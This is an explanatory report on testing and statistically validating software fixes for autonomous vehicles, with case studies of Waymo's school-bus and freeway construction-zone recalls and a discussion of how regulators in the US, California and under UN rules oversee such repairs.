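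If a serious problem appears, the developer can roll the vehicles back to the previous policy. This also helps identify the cause, since a failure that stops after the rollback and returns when the update is reinstalled probably comes from the update. But the rollback also brings back the failure that the update was meant to fix. It may not work if the new version changed the map format or the sensor settings, so the developer should test the rollback before the release.

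The threshold for investigating the update should allow for random variation in weekly failures. Suppose the improved policy causes an average of two road-worker failures a week across the fleet. If three failures in a week trigger an investigation, a successful update will trigger one in 32% of weeks. Raising the threshold to six reduces this to 1.7%, while an update that fixed nothing would reach the threshold in 93% of weeks. Any failure that injures someone should trigger an investigation regardless of the count.

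### Counting failures before and after the update

To compare the two periods, let X₀ be the number of failures before the update and T₀ the exposure, which can be trips, miles or encounters. X₁ and T₁ are the values afterwards. The failure rates are X₀/T₀ and X₁/T₁. If the update had no effect, each of the X₀ + X₁ failures would have a chance of

T₁ / (T₀ + T₁)

of falling in the later period. With equal exposure, this is a coin toss.

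In the invented fleet, road-worker failures fall from 10 a week to 2. With one week on each side, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × [C(12,0) + C(12,1) + C(12,2)] / 2¹² = 158 / 4,096 ≈ 0.039.

Longer periods with the same weekly counts give a more precise answer:

| Weeks on each side | Failures before | Failures after | p-value | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
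| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 6% to 98% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.0015 | 40% to 95% |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 0.000003 | 57% to 92% |

A large improvement in a fairly common failure is therefore detectable within a few weeks. The calculation treats the failures as independent, which they may not be. If five of the ten weekly failures happened at one worksite and that worksite closed, the count would halve without any fix.

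A rate per encounter is better than a rate per mile for judging the repair, because it doesn't depend on how often the situation arises. Favarò and colleagues allow for both kinds of rate in Waymo's checks on traffic rules. To calculate the rate per encounter, the developer has to count successful encounters as well as failures. As with the pass criterion, the developer can't rely on the policy's own detections to find them.

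### Failures too rare to count

A failure that occurs once in 10 million trips happens about once every 20 weeks in this fleet. By the rule of three, the developer needs 30 million trips without a failure, or about 60 weeks, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than before. Even if the update removed 80% of these failures, the chance of going 60 weeks without one would be only 55%.

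This assumes that the developer knows the old rate. If it observed three failures in the 60 weeks before the update and none in the 60 weeks after, the p-value would be 0.25. With equal periods and no failures after the update, the developer would need at least six failures before it to get a p-value below 0.05, which would typically take 120 weeks of observation before the update and another 120 after.

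Kalra and Paddock (2016) argued early on, in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, that road miles alone cannot show that autonomous vehicles are safe and that developers would need other ways to test them. They estimated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

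According to Fortune (2016), people in the US drove about 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,028 died on the roads, or one death per 94 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. When the article was published, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Fleets have since grown much larger. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened an investigation, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, driving 280 million miles would take about 140 weeks. Waymo says it had driven more than 270 million miles in total by the end of June 2026.

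But those miles come from many versions of the software, and a new version starts with none. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo also uses data from earlier releases if they are still relevant to the new version's behaviour. This is sensible for parts of the driving that haven't changed, but earlier data can't rule out a regression from the latest update. For rare failures, the developer has to rely mainly on simulated and staged encounters and use road data to check for large errors.

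### What distorts the comparison

Seasons change how often a situation arises. If roadworks become half as common in winter, an unchanged policy will have 5 failures a week instead of 10. Its failure rate per encounter will stay at 20%, unless winter also changes the encounters themselves, for instance because more happen in the dark.

Fleet growth can raise the raw count of failures. NHTSA estimated Waymo's fleet at 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, and NHTSA (2026) listed 3,871 in a recall the following June. If each vehicle had driven as much as before and failed at the same rate, the number of failures would have almost doubled.

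Moving to new areas can change the number and difficulty of encounters. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares its driving in each new city with a proven baseline and refines the software if necessary. To judge a fix, the developer could compare results from before and after the update only in areas it served throughout both periods, and report the new areas separately.

Other software changes make it hard to say what caused an improvement. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo installed its school-bus remedy between 5 and 17 November 2025 in a release that also changed other behaviour around school buses, so a fall in violations could have come from any of these changes. Because vehicles received the release on different days, investigators would have to sort incidents by software version as well as by date. Longer observation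 makes the cause harder to identify, because a 60-week period would probably include many further updates.

Unreported failures can hide an improvement or create a false one. NHTSA learned of the school-bus problem from a media report about one incident in Atlanta. The agency considered earlier, similar incidents highly likely, given how far the fleet had driven. Publicity can change the share of failures that people report. If outsiders report 30% of road-worker failures before the update and 90% afterwards, a true fall from 10 a week to 2 will look like a fall from 3 to 1.8.

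The choice of baseline period can also exaggerate a fix, for the same reason that some failures disappear on a rerun. If a week with 16 road-worker failures prompts the update, the baseline should also include ordinary weeks before it.

Running both policies at the same time removes much of this distortion. The developer could randomly assign half the vehicles in each city to the candidate, so that both groups drive in the same season and on similar streets. After four weeks, there would typically be 20 road-worker failures under the old policy and 4 under the candidate, which gives the same p-value of 0.0015 as the two-week comparison above. However, the candidate would have prevented about 16 of the old policy's failures, and allowing them is hard to justify when a well-tested fix for a dangerous failure is available. As a compromise, the developer could release the candidate gradually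 across cities and compare updated cities with those still on the old policy.

### Restricting the operating domain in the meantime

Restricting the operating domain can also be a stopgap while engineers work on a repair. NHTSA (2026) lists Waymo's restrictions after the flooded-road incident as an "interim remedy". In the road-rate formula R = Σ w_s p_s, such a restriction reduces w_s, the share of trips in the dangerous stratum, but doesn't change p_s, the policy's failure rate there.

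The failure count can't distinguish the two. Suppose the developer routes vehicles around known roadworks and avoids 80% of encounters with road workers:

| | Encounters per week | Failure rate per encounter | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy, no restriction | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Deployed policy, restricted | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Candidate policy, no restriction | 50 | 4% | 2 |
| Candidate policy, restricted | 10 | 4% | 0.4 |

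The restriction prevents as many failures as the repair and can start the same day. But the policy remains just as dangerous to any workers the vehicles still encounter.

A restriction can also shift risk to other driving. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing access to freeways could change the routes and lengths of rides. Trips on surface streets may involve more pedestrians and junctions, so the developer should estimate the effect on all driving before it imposes the restriction.

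The restriction also reduces how often vehicles have the encounters that would test the repair. Collecting 100 road-worker encounters takes two weeks without the limit and ten weeks with it. Under a complete ban, ordinary service produces no evidence about the repair, and a long period without incidents shows only that the vehicles stayed away. Evidence then has to come from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving. CBS News reports that Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel during its latest suspension.

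The developer can lift the limit in stages, as it would release an update. It might first let a few supervised vehicles drive past worksites, then a few driverless ones in daylight. Each stage should last for a fixed number of worksite encounters rather than a fixed time, since a month may include very few, and the next should begin only if the failure rate is acceptable.

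## Recalls whose software fixes were tested by later events

Waymo has twice updated its whole fleet to correct a dangerous behaviour and then had more incidents of the same kind, first with stopped school buses and later with closed freeway lanes. Public documents give the dates of both updates and many of the incidents, so outsiders can tell which of those incidents came after each update. In its filings, Waymo gives almost no detail about how it tested the updates and doesn't say which of the faulty components, if any, were learned.

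### A regression around school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo vehicle in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA, the vehicle stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

Waymo explained the fault in its December recall report to NHTSA (25E084). Its software has features that keep the vehicle from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and these had been in place for some time without causing the fault. Then a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a vehicle that was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority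 vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the path.

The August release therefore caused a regression, because a change to prediction broke a behaviour that depended on it. Comparing the old and new releases on stopped-bus scenarios could have revealed this, but a test that ended as soon as the vehicle stopped would have recorded a pass.

This explanation probably covers only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, and Atlanta's district had reported six since May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Some of the other 13 of these 25 incidents may have had the same cause without leading to a citation, but any that happened before the August release must have had a different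 cause. Waymo also says its engineers found the fault while analysing an increase in such events, which implies that a few had happened before.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the stated cause doesn't match the videos. In many of the incidents, he writes, the vehicle did not visibly stop or even slow down. Austin's school transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, made the same observation in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A vehicle that never slows may not have recognised the bus or its signals, and teaching it to stay stopped would not help. The videos can't establish the cause without the vehicle's logs, but together with the early Atlanta cases they make a single cause unlikely.

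### What Waymo disclosed about the fix

On 30 October 2025, a Waymo safety committee decided to release the repair as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the vehicle no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm.

Waymo's only statement about testing in the recall report is that installation followed "successful validation". It doesn't give the number of scenarios, the types of bus, the pass criterion or the failure rate, or say whether it tested in simulation, on a track or in supervised driving. The first installation came six days after the decision. That is enough time for many simulated runs but leaves little for supervised driving past real buses, although the engineers may have started testing earlier in October.

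The change could also have side effects, because a stopped vehicle is sometimes in the way. A paired control could check that the vehicle still makes room for an ambulance behind it after the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its arm. Waymo doesn't mention such a test either.

Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November, the day installation began, to say that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened after this assurance. In one, a vehicle drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the vehicle, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance.

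The five violations show that the assurance was premature. They are weaker evidence about the new software, because installation took until 17 November and some of the vehicles may still have been running the old version.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had developed an appropriate fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. It said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

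The December recall made official a software update that all 3,067 affected vehicles had already received by 17 November. Koopman counts the update and the recall as two failed repairs, but the recall report describes only one repair.

### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered to let Waymo use the district's buses and car park. Waymo brought two vehicles, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. In a statement quoted by Koopman, Waymo called the session "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". That suggests its engineers were also examining how well the vehicles recognised bus signals, although the recall report attributes the fault to a wrong priority.

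Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that the vehicles committed "another two or three violations" after the session. Waymo may have needed weeks to turn the recordings into training data and a new release, so these violations don't show that the session failed.

The session would have been a small test of the existing software. Even if the vehicles had responded correctly to all seven buses, and the seven were a random sample, their failure rate could still have been as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level. A car park also lacks the oncoming lanes, junctions and impatient drivers of a real bus stop. The session was more useful for collecting examples of lights and stop arms that the existing data might not contain.

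### A failure in which the vehicle stopped correctly

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo vehicle passed a school bus in Austin, this time because of a person's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. The bus was picking up students just before 8 a.m., with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo vehicle, which had no passengers, was coming from the opposite direction and was the first to stop.

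The vehicle then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Four other cars had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo vehicle. Nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

A test of the driving policy alone could miss this failure. The run passes if the simulator has no remote assistant, because the vehicle stops and waits, or if the simulated assistant always gives the right answer. The test has to include wrong and late answers, and the developer needs to know how often assistants give them.

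Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses, requests help at 500 of them, and wrongly receives "No" in 1% of those requests. It will pass five buses illegally even if the policy itself makes no mistakes. Retraining the policy to recognize bus signals with more confidence could reduce this number, because the vehicles would request help less often. The developer could also require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a vehicle pass something that looks like a school bus. This would delay some trips, but far fewer wrong answers would get through if the two assistants made their mistakes independently.

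### What the Austin count can show

Austin's figures are unusually complete because the district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. By the middle of January 2026 it had counted 24 violations by Waymo vehicles, according to School Transportation News. The dates in the district's letter make it possible to divide them roughly into three periods:

| Period | Violations | Approximate school weeks | Violations per week |
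|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the school year to 5 November | 14 | 10.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 20 November, mostly during installation | 5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 20 November to 14 January | 5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The first two periods total 12.7 weeks, based on the district's figure of 19 violations at an average of 1.5 a week. The last row assumes that schools were closed for three weeks.

With the before-and-after test from the previous section, the difference between the first and last periods has a p-value of about 0.8. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of nearly 80% to more than a doubling. Without the holiday adjustment, the later rate is 0.6 a week and the p-value is about 0.2. The count therefore neither confirms nor rules out the improvement Waymo claimed, though it does show that the problem continued.

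The count includes failures with different causes. The violation on 12 January followed a remote assistant's error, so it is weak evidence of whether the November update corrected the priority fault. Some of the 14 early violations may also have had other causes. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* describes videos going back to the first week of classes in August, before the faulty release was broadly deployed.

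The number of encounters may also have changed, since Koopman notes that Waymo had just expanded its service area in Austin. To calculate a rate per encounter, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered. It asked Waymo for this number in a letter sent on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

### Waymo's position and the case against it

In January 2026, Waymo said it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update". It also said its vehicles have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure covers all driving, so a fleet could do well on it and still be bad at stopping for school buses.

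Koopman tried to compare Waymo with Austin's human drivers. He divided the 24 violations by Waymo's roughly 200 vehicles in the city, which gives 12%, and estimated that about 1% of human drivers commit such a violation. But a robotaxi spends much more of the day driving than most private cars do. If each robotaxi meets ten times as many stopped buses as a private car, most of the gap disappears. Peña's claim that the vehicles were better than human drivers is just as hard to check, because he gave no violation rate per encounter with a stopped bus.

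Koopman's argument about repeat offences is stronger. About 98% of the drivers who received a violation notice in Austin's first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's vehicles share their software, so a mistake by one can recur in all the others until the company corrects it. It is therefore reasonable to expect the company to respond to a few violations as a single driver would, although this takes engineering work as well as a decision to be more careful.

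He also argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operating domain until it could prove that the fix worked. This would have been feasible because the district had a bus-tracking app and districts usually publish their stops and times. The district's proposal was simpler but would have taken the vehicles off the road for about eight hours each school day. Avoiding active bus routes during those hours would have disrupted service much less.

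### The recall query and what it has to resolve

NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that it had opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query is still open, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

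The published counts from Austin and Atlanta don't match NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the remedy. At most 10 of Austin's 24 violations happened after 17 November, and the latest of Atlanta's six was on 11 November. NHTSA must therefore know of incidents elsewhere or later in the winter, or have used a narrower definition that leaves out many of the early ones.

The incident rate may have fallen even though most incidents came after the remedy, because the period after the remedy was much longer than the period before it. If there were 12 incidents in the nine weeks before a repair and 20 in the 40 weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Even then, the remedy could be inadequate, since a vehicle that passes stopped school buses less often is still dangerous. NHTSA will also have to separate incidents caused by the priority fault from those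 caused by recognition failures or remote assistants' mistakes.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", The Straits Times reported. This is fairly good evidence of a real reduction. Excluding the summer holidays, there were roughly 20 weeks of school from April to early November. At Austin's winter rate of about one violation a week, that city alone would have had about 20 violations in that time. If the true rate had fallen by 90%, about two would still have been expected, with a 14% chance of none.

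But citations may miss violations, since a school bus without cameras may record nothing. Waymo may also have changed where or when its vehicles drive, or how its assistants answer. If the improvement began around March, a later change probably caused much of it, and the November 2025 update may have been insufficient. In that case, Waymo's statement and NHTSA's doubts about the remedy could both be justified.

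### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's first mitigation for its freeway construction zone failures was too narrow. Its recall report to NHTSA (26E035) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures that improved how the fleet learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes differently, by driving between the cones.

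| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents at closed ramps in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the software remedy |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
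| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars the vehicles from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, without a software remedy |

Waymo's first recall filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating procedures. The company gave more detail on 2 July but again left out test results. It also didn't say what the software had to achieve before freeway driving could resume. Freeway driving resumed nine days after installation began. In a statement to Motor1 (*Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*), the company stressed that it had restricted its freeway operations voluntarily and had informed regulators itself.

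The later counts come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's summary of the second recall, numbered 26E086. Its dates don't fully agree with those from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), whose spokesperson said that three vehicles entered a construction zone on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Either there were two such groups within five days, or one of the dates is wrong. In both accounts, the incidents came after the June remedy.

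These counts contain no incidents between 25 June and 1 October. That 14-week gap might have made the repair look successful, but it could easily have been luck. The 13 incidents in the first recall happened on only three dates, and vehicles that reach the same closure on the same night are not independent tests. Freeway service started in 2025, so those three dates fell within a period of at least 19 weeks. At that rate, an unchanged policy would have had at least a 12% chance of going the next 14 weeks without an incident. Roadworks may also have been less frequent on the routes the fleet used over the summer.

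Judging by its wording, the June remedy may have been too narrow in one respect. It improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". On 6 November, a Waymo vehicle in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. If the vehicle detected no sign of a construction zone, that improvement would not have applied. The remedy also slowed the vehicle in suspected construction zones, which would not help if it failed to detect one.

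The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which are all of Waymo's driverless vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It includes the sixth generation of the driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. The vehicles stay off freeways until a software remedy is ready.

### Two more repairs that need follow-up

On the same day, Waymo filed the recall over manual traffic control. AutoSpies describes the collision on 8 May 2026 that led to it. After cross traffic hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the vehicle moved off and hit another vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. As in the school-bus fault, it had stopped correctly and then started again too soon. A test of the repair therefore needs to hide the officer after the vehicle stops and check that it keeps waiting.

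Waymo began installing that repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November, so it was already in use when the recall became public. Too little driving has happened since then to judge the repair by comparing counts from before and after.

Waymo's interim restriction for flooded roads may also have been too narrow. It took effect in April 2026, but CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. Waymo had told NHTSA that the restriction was for higher-speed roads, so it may have worked as designed but left slower streets unprotected.

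### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA had already opened a similar query into a remedy for a much larger fleet. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the US because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall's software update added warnings and controls. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query after crashes involving updated cars and its own preliminary tests. The agency was also concerned that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it.

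Autopilot requires a driver to supervise it, so the recall remedy depends on how people respond to warnings, which a simulation of the driving software can't show. Waymo's vehicles have no driver to warn, but the NTSB's account of the January incident shows that people can also affect whether Waymo's fixes work.

### What US regulators require after a repair

NHTSA does not approve driving systems or their updates in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. When a manufacturer files a recall, it describes the defect, the events that led to the recall, and how the remedy differs from the recalled part. Waymo's recall reports have no entry for test results.

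NHTSA reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) that the manufacturer then has to send eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. These mainly track how many recalled vehicles have received the remedy, which is useful when millions of owners have to visit a garage. But Waymo owns its vehicles and can update all of them within two weeks, so a completion rate of 100% is almost no evidence that the repair works.

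NHTSA can demand much more when it investigates. Its December 2025 letter asked Waymo for:

- every test, simulation and analysis related to the school-bus behaviour, with the measures and criteria it used;
- every relevant software change since March 2020, the reason for it and the versions before and after;
- the software version and video for each incident;
- the criteria by which the vehicle or a remote assistant decides whether to pass a stopped bus.

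A company that doesn't answer fully and promptly can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. With this material, NHTSA could check whether the validation scenarios included buses seen from side streets, different light patterns and wrong answers from assistants. But in the letter, NHTSA asks for whatever evidence the company has and doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a maximum failure rate. A limited set of tests would satisfy the request, although it might persuade NHTSA that the remedy was inadequate.

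### California's conditions

California can limit a fleet's size, locations and speed, or the weather in which it operates, under rules that took effect in stages from April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state's freeway ban on Waymo will last until the company shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". CBS News reports that the DMV wants evidence that the vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and will then decide whether freeway driving can resume.

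This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the data. But the DMV has not announced how many construction zones the vehicles must pass or how many failures it would accept. The November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May, so another description of improved software should not be enough.

The state's general mileage requirement would do little to confirm this fix. A manufacturer must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and then 50,000 without one, before it can apply to deploy a light vehicle commercially. If Waymo's fleet drove at least two million miles a week in autumn 2026, as it did in 2025, the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November amount to at most about one per million miles. An unchanged policy would usually complete 50,000 ordinary miles without an incident, so evidence that the fix works has to come from driving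 through a large number of closed lanes.

The *Los Angeles Times* article "California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways" (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling. This decline is relevant to whether the fleet as a whole should operate, but it can't replace evidence about how the vehicles behave around closed lanes.

### Safety cases and monitoring in service

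California also requires a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, is also based on a safety case. The developer states its safety claims, supports them with arguments and evidence, and revises them when the product changes or experience on the road contradicts them. The standard uses measurable indicators to detect such contradictions. For school buses, an indicator might be the number of illegal passes per 10,000 encounters, with a limit that the developer sets before the update.

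UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a failure rate or a number of tests, so a developer could follow it and still choose a limit that a school district would reject. The standard would still help in a case like Austin's, because the first few violations after the update would oblige the developer to re-examine its claim that the vehicles stop for buses, whether or not a regulator had asked.

UN rules give public authorities a larger role than US rules do. Countries that apply them approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and a change that affects the approved system can require a new assessment. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service, correct the gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the approval authority. The authority could ask for a repair's test results before the update reaches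 the fleet. In the US, NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school-bus remedy almost a year after Waymo installed it.
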